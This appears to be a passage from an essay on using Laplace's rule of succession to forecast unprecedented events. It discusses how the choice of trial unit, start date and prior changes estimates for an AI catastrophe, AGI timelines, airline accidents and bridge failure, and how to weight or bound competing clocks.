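Model releases are another possible unit. Each new model may have faults that its developer missed, and a fault is perhaps most likely to cause harm soon after release. Nobody agrees on which releases to include, so these numbers are only illustrative. If developers have released 80 important models since ChatGPT and will release 30 in 2027, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 30/(80 + 30 + 1), or 27 per cent. Counting every minor update might multiply both numbers by five, which would barely change the answer.

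Hours of work by AI agents are in some ways the most natural unit, because an agent can act without a person approving each step. No public total exists for the whole industry, but if agent-hours grow at a constant rate, the estimate requires only that rate. If they double every six months, the coming year will contain three times as many as all previous years combined, and the estimated chance of a catastrophe in that year is 75 per cent. If they double every four months, the estimate is 88 per cent.

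These figures are hard to believe, and the record since 2022 gives some reason to doubt them. By the end of 2024, ChatGPT had accumulated only 0.26 billion user-years. A forecaster who applied the formula to user-years at that point and correctly predicted the growth in users would have put the chance of a catastrophe by the end of 2026 at 85 per cent. Counting calendar years from ChatGPT's release would have put it at 49 per cent. If no catastrophe occurs by the end of 2026, the calendar count will have given that outcome over three times the probability that the user-year count did.

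User-years may also measure the wrong thing. Someone who asks a chatbot to rewrite an email adds to the count, but that use seems very unlikely to kill 1,000 people. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, forecasters most often expected a major AI disaster to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. Hours in which AI controls power grids, hospitals or weapons would be a better unit. If those hours stay a constant fraction of total use, counting them instead gives the same estimate, because the fraction cancels. If the fraction in 2027 is twice its past average, the estimate rises from 34 to 50 per cent.

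### Starting from a lower probability

All of the estimates so far use Laplace's prior, which makes them very high when the record is short. A lower first-trial probability, as Davidson recommends, lowers them by adding the prior's median wait to the length of the record.

Suppose a forecaster starts, before seeing any record, with a 1 in 100 chance of a catastrophe in one year at the 2027 level of exposure. With one virtual success, this adds 99 such years to the denominator. Counting years from ChatGPT gives a chance of 1/(99 + 4.1 + 1), or 1.0 per cent. Counting user-years instead turns the 99 years into 89.1 billion user-years and gives 0.9/(89.1 + 1.78 + 0.9), also 1.0 per cent. The table compares these results with those for a first-trial probability of 1 in 10.

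| Clock and start date | No added wait | First-trial probability of 1/10 | First-trial probability of 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years from 1956 | 1.4% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Years from ChatGPT | 20% | 7.1% | 1.0% |
| Model releases (illustrative) | 27% | 7.9% | 1.0% |
| User-years, no growth | 34% | 8.3% | 1.0% |
| Agent-hours, doubling every six months | 75% | 9.7% | 1.0% |

The highest estimate is more than 50 times the lowest in the first column, eight times in the second, and less than twice in the last. But the agreement in the last column comes from the prior, which four years without an event barely change.

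A low first-trial probability also doesn't settle the choice of clock as completely as the table suggests. The 1 in 100 described a year with 900 million users. Another forecaster might have chosen it in November 2022 for the first year after ChatGPT's release, which contained only about 54 million user-years. For that forecaster, the median wait is 99 × 0.054, or about 5.3 billion user-years, and the chance in 2027 is

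0.9/(5.3 + 1.78 + 0.9) = 11 per cent.

Both forecasters would say that they started from 1 per cent a year and counted users. Because the number of users is growing so fast, a probability per year means little unless the forecaster specifies which year it applies to.

### Published forecasts of a catastrophe

Published forecasts also vary a great deal, partly because they use different definitions. On Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, 36 forecasters gave a 25 per cent chance of an event causing at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage. In October 2025, 41 forecasters gave it 40 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a smaller event, killing at least 50 people or causing $100 billion in damage. Its median expert gave that a 62 per cent chance by 2050 and, if it does happen, a one in four chance that it happens by 2031. Multiplying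 the two gives about 16 per cent by 2031. The experts therefore gave the smaller disaster a lower chance over the next few years than the Metaculus forecasters gave the larger one. The questions' rules differ in other ways, but the two groups probably disagree about the risk itself.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative instead asked AI experts about separate kinds of risk. In its *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts gave 18 of 24 kinds more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), the estimates covered 2025 to 2030, and the highest, 21.5 per cent, was for AI with dangerous capabilities. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85 per cent.

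The headings are not independent, since the same disaster could belong under several of them. Adding them up this way is the same mistake as treating 36 pairs of nuclear states as separate forecasts. The definition is also very broad. It covers more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or an intangible harm such as the collapse of privacy, which some people would say has already happened.

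The next table compares some of these forecasts with the formula, using the record up to the date of each forecast. Samotsvety (2024) asked its members about an AI calamity within ten years, apparently one with at least a million deaths.

| Forecast | Event | Forecasters | Formula, from 1956 | Formula, from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety, October 2024 | A million deaths within ten years | 9.7% | 13% | 84% |
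| Metaculus, October 2025 | 1,000 deaths or $200 billion before 2032 | 40% | 8% | 68% |
| Manifold, February 2026 | AI blamed for 1,000 deaths by the end of 2035 | 73% | 12% | 75% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | 50 deaths or $100 billion by the end of 2050 | 62% | 26% | 87% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | A tenth of humanity by 2100, if AI progress is rapid | 10% | 51% | 95% |

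For the smaller disasters, the forecasters' probabilities fall between the estimates from the two start dates, although Manifold's 73 per cent comes from a market with very few traders and includes the deaths from self-driving cars. For the largest disasters, the forecasters' probabilities are far below both estimates. The formula cannot account for how much harder it is to kill hundreds of millions of people than to kill 50.

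We can also work out what first-trial probability each forecast implies. If a forecast gives probability p over t years, and the record is T years long, the median wait in the prior must be

t/p − T − t.

If we count from ChatGPT's release, the Metaculus forecast implies a median wait of about 6 years and the Samotsvety forecast implies about 91. The experts' forecast for the death of a tenth of humanity implies about 670 years if AI progress is rapid. If progress is slow, they gave a probability of 2 per cent, which implies about 3,650 years. The fivefold difference in probability comes from what AI might be able to do by 2030, which counts of past years or users don't include.

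Individual forecasters disagree just as widely about a single event. The six estimates behind Samotsvety's 9.7 per cent range from 1 to 40 per cent. One forecaster put the chance of superintelligent AI within ten years at about 40 per cent, and the chance that it would cause a million deaths at about 70 per cent. Multiplying the two gives about 28 per cent, without counting the years that have passed without such an event. Others can dispute each judgement directly, although neither is based on a historical record.

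## Principles for choosing the unit and the start date

Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe in 2027 ranged from 1.4 to 75 per cent, depending on the trial unit and start date. A useful principle would exclude some of these choices for reasons unrelated to the estimates they produce. Laplace's rule assumes a constant hazard, so the most direct proposal is to choose a unit in which the hazard is constant.

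### Finding a clock with a constant hazard

Suppose the hazard at time s is λ(s), which may rise and fall. Divide time into very short slices of length δ. Each slice is then a trial with a success probability of about λ(s)δ, as in *On Goodness of Fit Tests For Models of Neuronal Spike Trains* (2009). Now redraw the timeline, giving each slice a length of λ(s)δ instead of δ. This stretches the dangerous periods and shrinks the safe ones until the chance of an event per unit of length is the same everywhere. The length of the new timeline up to time t is

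Λ(t) = ∫₀ᵗ λ(s) ds.

Statisticians call this kind of rescaled clock operational time. A Poisson process with a varying rate becomes one with a constant rate of one event per unit of operational time. *A characterisation of the reconstructed birth-death process through time rescaling* (2019) credits the general theorem to Meyer (1971) and Papangelou (1972).

A forecaster who knew λ(s) would not need Laplace's rule at all, but it is enough to know its shape. Write λ(s) = c·h(s), where h(s) is known and the constant c is not. The exposure ratio is then

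R = ∫_T^(T+t) h(s) ds ÷ ∫₀^T h(s) ds,

and c cancels. Someone who counts warhead-years is taking h(s) to be the number of warheads, and someone who counts calendar years is taking it to be constant. A choice of clock is therefore a claim about how the danger has varied, and it can be wrong.

A clock chosen in advance also cannot remove unpredictable variation in the rate. *Modelling and understanding count processes through a Markov-modulated non-homogeneous Poisson process framework* (2020) applies operational time to a process whose rate depends partly on a hidden state that switches at random. Rescaling time removes the predictable variation but not the variation caused by the switching. Nuclear war may be similar, since a clock could account for the number of warheads but not for crises, which we cannot foresee.

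Aviation, where accidents have happened, illustrates the principle. In Boeing's annual summaries, take-off, initial climb, final approach and landing make up about 6 per cent of a 90-minute jet flight but account for more than half of fatal accidents. Cruising makes up 57 per cent of the time and accounts for roughly a tenth of fatal accidents. Flights are therefore a better unit than hours, since a longer flight mostly adds cruising.

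Flights are still not a perfect unit. A ten-hour flight has about 11 times as much cruising as a 90-minute flight and the same amount of everything else. If cruising accounts for 10% of the risk of a 90-minute flight, the ten-hour flight is about twice as risky (0.9 + 0.1 × 11). Suppose an airline has made a million 90-minute flights without a fatal accident and now plans 50,000 ten-hour flights.

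| Clock | Exposure so far | Planned exposure | Chance of a fatal accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 1.5 million | 500,000 | 25% |
| Flights | 1 million | 50,000 | 4.8% |
| Flights, with each long one counted as two | 1 million | 100,000 | 9.1% |

The last row is the closest to operational time. Flights are wrong by a factor of about two and hours by almost three. (All three estimates are too high for a modern airline, because the records of other airlines justify a much lower prior than Laplace's.)

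The hazard per flight changes over decades, even for flights of the same length. The MIT statistician Arnold Barnett estimates that a passenger's risk of death fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. If the risk of an accident fell by the same factor, one flight in the 1970s should count as about 40 flights today.

We know all this only because aircraft have crashed. If an event has never happened, the probability of that record is e^(−cH), where c is the event's rate per unit of exposure and H is the total exposure on the chosen clock. On any clock, a small enough c brings this probability as close to 1 as we like, and how the exposure was spread over the period makes no difference. The record therefore gives no reason to prefer one clock over another unless the forecaster adds a prior for c.

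### Testing a clock on events that have happened

The best reply to this objection is to test the clock on near-misses and other precursors, or on similar events elsewhere. *Testing procedures based on maximum likelihood estimation for Marked Hawkes processes* (2024) gives a version of the time-change theorem in which the rescaled events form a Poisson process with a constant rate if and only if the assumed hazard is right. On the right clock, the gaps between events follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so about 63 per cent of them are shorter than the mean. Neuroscientists use this to test models of how nerve cells fire, as *On Firing Rate Estimation for Dependent Interspike Intervals* (2013) explains. If the gaps get steadily longer on a given clock, that clock is speeding up relative to the danger.

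In the earlier example, a country's flights grew by 11 per cent a year, and 70 years passed without a certain kind of accident. Suppose its records also contain ten near-misses of that kind, five of them in the first 35 years. Those years contain half the calendar time but only 2.5 per cent of the flights. If near-misses had a constant rate per flight, the chance of at least five of the ten occurring in those years would be about 1 in 400,000, so the insurer could safely stop using flights as the trial unit.

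Even a single near-miss can help distinguish a constant rate per year from a constant rate per flight if it came early. A near-miss in the first 35 years is 20 times as likely with a constant rate per year as with a constant rate per flight, while one in the last 35 years is only about twice as likely with a constant rate per flight as with a constant rate per year.

The test's reliability depends on how closely the precursor is related to the event. When the number of aircraft in the same airspace doubles, bird strikes may double, but the number of pairs that could collide roughly quadruples. Using bird strikes as the precursor would therefore lead to the wrong trial unit for mid-air collisions, and using near-collisions would lead to a better one. Changes in reporting can also distort the test, because if pilots become more willing to admit mistakes, near-misses will seem more frequent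 even when flying is as safe as before.

### Deriving the clock from a causal model

When an event has no precursors, a forecaster can still choose a unit by asking how the event would come about. Davidson, for example, used a model of technological progress to argue that each 1% increase in cumulative research has the same chance of producing AGI. Similarly, a laboratory infection requires someone to handle a pathogen, so worker-years are a better unit than laboratory-years, and hours spent handling the pathogen would be better still.

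A causal model can also show what a plausible clock leaves out. The bridge from the first section will carry as many lorries in the next ten years as in the past 90, so counting lorries gives a 50 per cent chance of failure. But in welded steel, the fatigue damage from each crossing rises with roughly the cube of the stress. If the new lorries put 26 per cent more stress on the steel, each does twice the damage, so R rises from 1 to 2 and the chance of failure rises to 67 per cent.

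But fatigue accumulates, so the hazard per unit of damage should rise as the bridge ages, whereas Laplace's rule assumes it is constant. An engineer who trusts the fatigue model enough to accept this should use it instead of Laplace's rule to calculate the bridge's remaining life. Causal models are therefore most useful for choosing a trial unit when, as with AGI, we know roughly what drives the hazard but not how close the event is.

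### Applying indifference to the most basic variable

The paradoxes of indifference arise because the answer can depend on whether we assign equal probabilities to lengths or areas, or to years or births. Huemer (2009), in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, proposes that we assign equal probabilities at the level that explains the others. In one example, Sue took between one and two hours to drive 100 miles, so her average speed was between 50 and 100 miles per hour. If all durations are equally likely, the chance that the trip took less than an hour and a half is 1/2. If all speeds are equally likely, the chance is 2/3, because a trip that short requires an average speed above 66.7 miles per hour. Huemer prefers 2/3, since Sue's speed over a fixed distance causes the duration.

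At first sight, his proposal excludes calendar years as a clock for AGI, because researchers' work explains progress in AI and the passing of time does not. Davidson had good reasons to reject a clock based on researcher-years, which gave a 71 per cent chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036. But a forecaster who followed the proposal might conclude that the chance of success per researcher-year is the basic quantity and hold it constant.

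What one researcher achieves depends on what others have already done. The level of technology that AGI requires is therefore more basic than the amount of research, because it explains how much research is needed. But we could still spread our probabilities evenly over either the level of technology or its logarithm. Neither explains the other, so we cannot use Huemer's proposal to decide whether to count absolute or percentage improvements. Davidson's clock differs from some of its rivals on this choice.

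Huemer accepts that some cases will remain undecided, either because their probabilities are indeterminate or because deciding them requires a further principle. We may also not know the most basic level, just as chemists once did not know that atoms have parts. He suggests using the most basic level we know of and, when we discover a deeper one, adopting the beliefs we would have had if we had known about it all along. A forecaster who learns that computing power drives AI progress should therefore redo the whole calculation instead of adjusting the old estimate.

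Huemer also uses his proposal to defend Laplace's rule. If every sequence of outcomes were equally likely, the next trial would always have an even chance of producing the event, however many trials had passed without it. Huemer replies that the underlying chance explains the outcomes, so we should treat every value of that chance as equally likely, instead of every sequence. After N trials without the event, this gives a probability of 1/(N+2) that the next trial will produce it, but the argument takes the choice of trials as given.

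Smithson, in *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism*, objects that the argument assumes the chance of the event is stable over time. Huemer had anticipated this objection. If we give a stable chance a prior probability of only 1 per cent, and otherwise treat each trial as a fair coin toss, then 20 trials without the event raise the probability of a stable chance to 99.8 per cent, because 20 tosses in a row rarely come out the same way.

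Smithson answers with a different rival hypothesis, in which the chance has been stable until now but the event is certain from the next trial onwards. This hypothesis fits a record of trials without the event exactly as well as a chance that stays stable, so no number of such trials can make it less probable relative to a stable chance. If we started by giving it 10 per cent and a stable chance 90 per cent, our estimate for the next trial would stay above 10 per cent even after a million trials without the event.

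Ten per cent seems too high a probability for the turning point to come at one particular moment, since every past trial was as good a candidate and none of them was the turning point. But inferring that turning points are rare because we haven't seen one is Laplace's reasoning again. A forecaster who thinks conditions are about to change therefore needs evidence about the change other than the event's absence from past trials.

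### Requiring invariance under a change of scale

Harold Jeffreys and Edwin Jaynes approached ignorance by asking which changes in the description of a problem should not affect a forecast. Monton and Kierland apply this idea to their park visitor who knows nothing about geysers. The visitor's prediction of how much longer a geyser will last should not depend on whether it is Monday or Tuesday. If the stopwatch beside the geyser turns out to count years instead of minutes, the visitor should keep the same numbers and change only the unit. These requirements lead to the scale-invariant prior, under which the choice of time unit does not affect the forecast.

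We can count births in thousands or billions and get the same forecast, but this doesn't help us choose whether to count births or years. When the birth rate varies, no fixed conversion factor turns births into years.

*Ignorance and Indifference* (Norton 2008) questions even the argument about units. Jaynes imagined two experimenters who measure time in different units and claimed that, if both are completely ignorant, they must be in the same state of knowledge. Norton points out that they know how their units are related. If one uses minutes and the other seconds, the first will always get a number one sixtieth as large. Invariance is therefore a plausible requirement here, but it does not follow from complete ignorance. This matters little to forecasters, who have strong practical reasons not to let the answer depend on whether they count in months or years.

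Norton's other criticism is more damaging. If we know only that a quantity x lies between 0 and 1, we could equally describe it as 1 − x or as 1 − √(2x − x²). Both also run from 0 to 1, and applying either formula twice returns x, so Norton sees no reason for our beliefs to change under either description. The first description requires x to be as likely to be below 0.5 as above it, while the second requires it to be as likely to be below 0.5 as above 0.134. Both can hold only if x has no chance of lying between 0.134 and 0.5, and repeating the argument elsewhere gives every other interval zero probability too.

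Jaynes conceded in 1973 that a problem can be so underspecified that no solution satisfies all its invariances. So we can rely on invariance only when we already know which changes of description shouldn't affect the answer. We know that switching between months and years shouldn't, but we don't know this about switching between years and births.

### Fixing the start date

The usual advice is to start counting when the event became possible and present conditions arose. These dates can be far apart, such as 1949 and 2022 for a nuclear exchange. The earlier date is the better choice, because the event could have happened in the years between, and those years should usually get less weight than later ones rather than none.

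The start date should also not be the event that prompted the question, as the wedding is for Gott's wedding guests. But not every special moment causes this problem. Monton and Kierland imagine a park ranger who brings a visitor to see a geyser during the one phase when it shoots purple liquid. The visitor doesn't know whether that phase comes early or late in a geyser's life, so Gott's rule applies as well as at any other moment. The same may be true of a forecast made after a near-miss, if we don't know whether near-misses usually come early or late in a quiet record.

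Forecasters can avoid choosing a start date because of the estimate it gives by writing down the date and their reason for it before they calculate, although the date may still be wrong. Medical researchers register the main outcome of a trial in advance for the same purpose. This works less well here, because anyone who knows the formula can roughly predict the estimate that a start date of 1956 or 2012 will give. It is better to write down a general rule, such as counting from the first organised attempt to build the technology, and test it on technologies that did arrive, such as the aeroplane.

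### Two sceptical arguments

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, doubts that any theory of probability can avoid such choices. A 50-year-old smoker who runs marathons belongs to several classes with different death rates, and nothing about him determines which rate is his own. Philosophers usually raise this reference-class problem against defining probabilities as frequencies, but Hájek argues that other theories have versions of it. Theories based on equally possible cases must specify the cases, and theories that treat probability as a tendency must specify which set-up has that tendency. Some subjective theories avoid the problem by allowing almost any consistent beliefs, but he thinks they then fail to explain why probability should guide our decisions.

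Hájek's own answer is that probabilities are always conditional. Someone has one probability of death given that he smokes and another given that he runs, and no further fact makes either the true one. In the same way, 12.5 per cent might be the chance of AGI given a constant annual hazard since 1956. But Hájek concedes that this doesn't settle the practical question of which condition to rely on when we have to act.

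The problem is worse for events that have never happened. Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. For deaths, narrowing the class from all men to male smokers could raise or lower the rate. But if an event has never happened, every narrower class also has no occurrences, and narrowing only shortens the record. Each refinement therefore raises the estimate for the coming year, and a forecaster who kept refining would end up with a record of a few days and be nearly certain that the event would happen within the year.

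Norton's argument is more radical, because he denies that complete ignorance justifies any probability. In an example he takes from the economist John Maynard Keynes, we know only that a man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain. Indifference gives France a probability of 1/3, but 1/2 if we combine Ireland and Great Britain into the British Isles. Norton concludes that someone who knows nothing should give the same degree of support to every possibility and to any combination of possibilities that is not certain to be true.

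No probability distribution can represent ignorance of when an event will happen. Such ignorance would give equal support to the event happening within ten years, within a hundred years, and between ten and a hundred years from now. But the probability that it happens within a hundred years must equal the sum of the other two, so all three could be equal only if they were zero.

Norton (2010), in *Cosmic Confusions*, argues that Bayesian calculations treat a lack of support for a hypothesis as support for its denial. Laplace's uniform prior is open to this criticism because a forecaster who adopts it to express no opinion is already 99 per cent sure that the chance per trial is above 1 per cent.

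Norton seems right about complete ignorance, and his argument is a good reason to distrust an estimate that rests only on symmetry. But he accepts that we can assign equal probabilities when we know enough to identify the right set of possibilities. Forecasters often have this kind of knowledge. The airline knows that most accidents happen near the ground, and it is obvious that an empty laboratory is safe. His criticism therefore applies much less to clocks based on causes or precursors than to those based on indifference or invariance alone.

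### Applying the principles to AGI

The chance that AGI arrives between 2026 and 2036, if it has not arrived already, is a useful test of how much these principles rule out. The table uses R/(1+R) with no added wait, so only the clock and start date vary. It assumes that research grows by 11 per cent a year throughout and that the largest training run grows 1,600-fold over the decade.

| Clock and start date | Chance of AGI | Result |
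|---|---|---|
| Years from 5000 BC | 0.14% | Excluded |
| Years from 1650 | 2.6% | Excluded |
| Years from 1956 | 12.5% | Survives |
| Years from 2012 | 42% | Excluded |
| Researcher-years from 1956 | 65% | Excluded, with some doubt |
| 1% steps in the yearly workforce from 1956 | 23% | Survives |
| 1% rises in cumulative research from 1956 | 12.5% | Survives |
| Largest training run, from $1 of computing in 1956 | 13% | Survives |
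| Largest training run, from 10²¹ FLOP | 36% | Survives on one condition |

The rule that the event must have been possible at the start date excludes 5000 BC and 1650, since nobody could have built AGI before there were computers. The rule allows both 1945 and 1956, but starting in 1945 instead of 1956 lowers the calendar estimate only to 11 per cent.

One can argue for starting in 2012 because modern methods first clearly beat their rivals then. That is a reason to give earlier years less weight, but starting in 2012 gives them none. If each year before 2012 counts a quarter as much as a later one, the estimate is 26 per cent instead of 42. The late start for training runs makes sense only if one believes that no smaller system could have been an AGI, however good its software.

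Davidson's causal model excludes plain researcher-years. A test on precursors gives a less clear answer. Programs first got the better of leading human players at backgammon in 1979, draughts in 1994, chess and Othello in 1997, the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, Go in 2016 and two-player poker in 2017. Only one of these seven successes came in the first half of the period from 1956 to 2026. The probability of exactly one early success is 5.5 per cent if successes occur at a constant rate per calendar year, or per percentage rise in cumulative research. It is 15 per cent if the rate is constant per researcher-year, and 31 per cent if it is constant per step in the yearly workforce.

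The workforce clock, which Davidson passes over, therefore fits these precursors best, and his preferred clock fits them worst. Seven contests are too few to overturn his argument, particularly since programmers chose games they thought were within reach. But the results are a reason to keep the workforce clock and its estimate of 23 per cent.

The remaining estimates range from 12.5 to 36 per cent, so the highest is about three times the lowest. In the whole table, the highest is more than 450 times the lowest. Without the late start date for training runs, the highest remaining estimate is less than twice the lowest.

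None of the principles determines the first-trial probability, which now matters more than the unit or the start date. With Davidson's central value of 1/300 per year, the calendar estimate falls from 12.5 to 2.6 per cent, and the estimate from training runs since 10²¹ FLOP falls from 36 to 11 per cent. Davidson also finds that plausible changes to the first-trial probability affect his results more than changes to any other input. In his framework, anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5 per cent must do so mainly because they think it was reasonable in 1956, before any failures, to expect that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

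## Combining several units or reporting a range

After applying these principles, a forecaster may still have two or three defensible choices of trial unit and start date that give different estimates. A plain average doesn't account for the fact that some choices made it more likely that the event would not have happened by now. The usual remedy is to weight each choice's estimate by the probability that choice gave to the event not having happened.

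### Weighting clocks by the record

Suppose an event has not happened in 70 years, and a forecaster wants its probability over the next ten. Clock A counts years, so it has 70 past trials and ten future ones. Clock B counts a growing quantity and has 280 past trials and 120 future ones. The forecaster finds the clocks equally plausible, so she gives each a weight of one half. For both, she uses one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/100.

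With this prior, the chance of N trials in a row without the event is 99/(99+N). That is 99/169, or 59 per cent, on clock A and 99/379, or 26 per cent, on clock B. Multiplying each by its weight of one half gives 0.293 and 0.131, which sum to 0.424. Dividing each product by this total gives new weights of 69 per cent for clock A and 31 per cent for clock B.

The forecasts for the next ten years are 10/(99+70+10), or 5.6 per cent, on clock A and 120/(99+280+120), or 24.0 per cent, on clock B. Their average under the new weights is

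0.69 × 5.6 + 0.31 × 24.0 = 11.3 per cent.

If she had kept the weights equal, the average would have been 14.8 per cent.

Davidson at first thought updating the weights was optional, but then found that fixed weights lead to contradictions. In his example, a button either makes a sound on half of all presses or never makes one, and Alex gives each hypothesis a fixed weight of one half. Alex puts the chance of a sound at 1/4 on every press, so he gives three silent presses a probability of (3/4)³, or 42 per cent. But he also gives a 50 per cent chance to the button never making a sound, so three silent presses must be at least that likely. Someone could use these inconsistent probabilities to sell him a set of bets that is certain to lose. If he updates after each silent press, the chance of a sound falls from 1/4 to 1/6 and then to 1/10. Three silent presses then have a probability of 3/4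 × 5/6 × 9/10, or 56 per cent. Averaging the two hypotheses directly gives the same answer.

Clock B loses weight in the first example partly because of the prior. B has averaged four trials a year, so a first-trial probability of 1/100 makes an early event much more likely on B than on A. The forecaster could instead give B a median wait of 396 trials, which would make 70 years without an event equally likely on both clocks. The weights would then stay equal, B's forecast would fall to 15.1 per cent, and the average would be 10.3 per cent.

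A mixture also assumes that one of the clocks is right and the forecaster doesn't know which, but sometimes both matter. The bridge from the first section had a 10 per cent chance of failure counting years and 50 per cent counting lorries, so an equal mixture gives 30 per cent. But if age and traffic each contributed half of the risk so far, their exposures should be combined on a single clock. The exposure ratio is then the average of 1/9 and 1, or 0.56, and the chance of failure is 36 per cent. As future work, Davidson suggests a similar approach for AGI, using trials that combine labour and computing power.

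### Davidson's mixture for AGI

For his central estimate, Davidson gives an initial weight of 30 per cent each to calendar years, researcher-years and computing power, and 10 per cent to AGI being impossible. Half the weight on computing power goes to the model that starts counting at 10²¹ FLOP. The table reconstructs the calculation from his central priors, with $1 billion spent on the largest training run in 2036.

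| Hypothesis | Initial weight | Chance of no AGI by 2020 | Weight in 2020 | Chance of AGI, 2020–2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 30% | 82% | 32% | 4.2% |
| Researcher-years | 30% | 65% | 26% | 8.0% |
| Computing power from 1956 | 15% | 61% | 12% | 8.8% |
| Computing power from 10²¹ FLOP | 15% | 89% | 17% | 16% |
| AGI is impossible | 10% | 100% | 13% | 0% |

The weighted average is 7.3 per cent. Davidson's own table gives 7.5 per cent, which he reports as about 8 per cent. Updating the weights hardly matters here, since the initial weights give 7.4 per cent. Removing the hypothesis that AGI is impossible would raise the average to 8.3 per cent. *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* likewise finds that these refinements have little effect on the final numbers.

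Updating matters more when the clocks give very different probabilities that the event would already have happened. Davidson pairs the calendar clock with a version of the computing clock in which one doubling of computation is worth one doubling of research. That version made AGI by 2020 very likely, so its weight falls from 50 to 23 per cent once the absence of AGI by then is taken into account. The mixed forecast, which assumes high spending on computation, falls from 13 to 8.3 per cent.

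A model with a late start date avoids this penalty. The model that starts at 10²¹ FLOP gains weight in the table because it includes very few failures. That is reasonable if the forecaster would have given it a weight of 15 per cent in 1956. A forecaster who thought of the late start only because the earlier decades had passed without AGI should give it a lower starting weight, or those decades will count in its favour twice.

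Davidson says he set the weights by intuition. For his low estimate of 1 per cent, he puts no weight on computing power and 20 per cent on AGI being impossible. For his high estimate of 18 per cent, he puts 80 per cent on researcher-years and computing power together, and mostly uses late start dates. The two estimates also use different first-trial probabilities and growth forecasts, so the weights explain only part of the gap.

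Updating the central mixture to 2026 gives a 4.6 per cent chance of AGI by 2036, assuming that AGI has not already arrived and that the largest training run grows 1,600-fold over the decade.

### Why the mixture needs anchored priors

These calculations fail under Laplace's prior, which gives N trials without the event a probability of 1/(N+1). Dividing a clock into ten times as many trials barely changes its forecast but makes the same record about ten times less probable. In a mixture, most of that clock's weight then shifts to any other clock with longer trials. The table applies Laplace's rule to clocks A and B, with equal initial weights.

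| Trials | Forecast on A | Forecast on B | Updated weight on B | Mixed forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 12.3% | 29.9% | 20% | 15.9% |
| B's trials divided into tenths | 12.3% | 30.0% | 2.5% | 12.8% |
| A's trials divided into tenths | 12.5% | 29.9% | 71% | 24.9% |

Neither clock's forecast changes by more than 0.2 percentage points, but the mixed forecast nearly doubles between the last two rows. If the trials on one clock kept getting smaller, that clock's weight would approach zero.

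The effect is even stronger if the mixture allows for the event being impossible. Suppose someone in 1956 gave a 20 per cent chance that AGI is impossible and otherwise used Laplace's rule. With yearly trials, 64 years of failure raise the probability that AGI is impossible to 94 per cent, and the chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 is 1.1 per cent. With monthly trials, the chance of AGI in that period is 0.1 per cent. If AGI is assumed to be possible, both units give about 20 per cent.

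Shrinking the trial length to zero doesn't help. If every hazard rate λ gets equal weight, the likelihood of an event-free record of length T integrates to ∫₀^∞ e^(−λT) dλ = 1/T, which is not a probability because it depends on the unit of T. Seventy years gives 1/70, while the same period in months gives 1/840. The formula t/(T+t) therefore works for a single clock but provides no weight for a mixture.

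Anchored priors, which fix a median wait τ for each clock, solve the problem as they did for a single clock. The probability of an event-free record of length T is then τ/(τ+T) in any unit. With several clocks, the choice of τ affects each clock's weight as well as its forecast.

Even an anchored first-trial probability can be too high for a mixture. With yearly trials from 1956 and a 20 per cent initial weight on AGI being impossible, Davidson finds that a first-trial probability of 1/50 gives a 7.9 per cent chance of AGI by 2036. Raising it to 1/10 lowers the chance to 5.9 per cent, because the failed trials raise the weight on impossibility to 67 per cent. He considers such a large update implausible and takes this as a strong reason to prefer first-trial probabilities below 1/20.

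A forecaster with no view about τ can use the early part of the record to set the prior, then weight each clock by the probability of the rest of the record under it. After a quiet exposure of T₀, the formula gives the record a T₀/T probability of staying quiet until T, whatever the unit. Suppose clock A had reached ten of its 70 trials after ten years, and clock B 20 of its 280. The later record then has a probability of 14 per cent under A and 7 per cent under B, so the weights become two thirds and one third, and the mixed forecast is 18 per cent. However, choosing a different early period can change the weights.

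### Walley's interval

A forecaster can also keep a set of priors, rather than mixing them, and report the lowest and highest probabilities they give. This is the idea behind imprecise probability. The statistician Peter Walley developed a version for counts of outcomes in *Inferences from Multinomial Data* (1996). His standard example is drawing marbles from a bag whose contents are unknown.

Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, explains how it works. Every prior in the set has the same number of imaginary observations, s, but the priors differ in how many of these are successes. If v of them are successes, the probability of the event after N failures is v/(N+s). As v ranges from 0 to s, this gives an interval from

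0 to s/(N+s).

Bernard reports suggested values of 1 and 2 for s. After 70 years without the event, the chance of it happening in the next year is between 0 and 1.4 per cent if s is 1, and between 0 and 2.8 per cent if s is 2. A larger s gives a wider interval, and s is the number of observations needed to halve the interval's initial width.

In Walley's model with s = 1, the upper bound for several future trials comes from the prior whose one virtual observation is a success. That prior has no virtual failures, so the first-trial probability 1/γ is 1 and the earlier formula M/(γ−1+N+M) becomes M/(N+M). Sevilla and Erdil recommend this formula, written t/(T+t), as an estimate, whereas in Walley's model it is the top of a range that extends down to zero.

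The upper bound still depends on the trial count. It is 10/80, or 12.5 per cent, for clock A and 120/400, or 30 per cent, for clock B. With s = 1, dividing one clock's trials into smaller ones does not change the bound, but with s = 2 it does. For example, with s = 2, the upper bound for the ten-year earthquake forecast after ten quiet years is 67 per cent with one trial per decade and 74 per cent with yearly trials.

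Walley wanted his intervals not to depend on arbitrary choices about how to classify outcomes. If one of six marbles drawn from a bag is red, the software package imprecise101 gives the next marble a 14.3 to 28.6 per cent chance of being red when s is 1. Sorting the other five by colour or calling them all "not red" doesn't change that range. The number of draws is known in this example, but a forecaster has to decide how many trials a quiet century contains.

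The lower bound is even less useful. It starts at zero and stays there however many trials pass without the event, so the interval never rules out a negligible risk.

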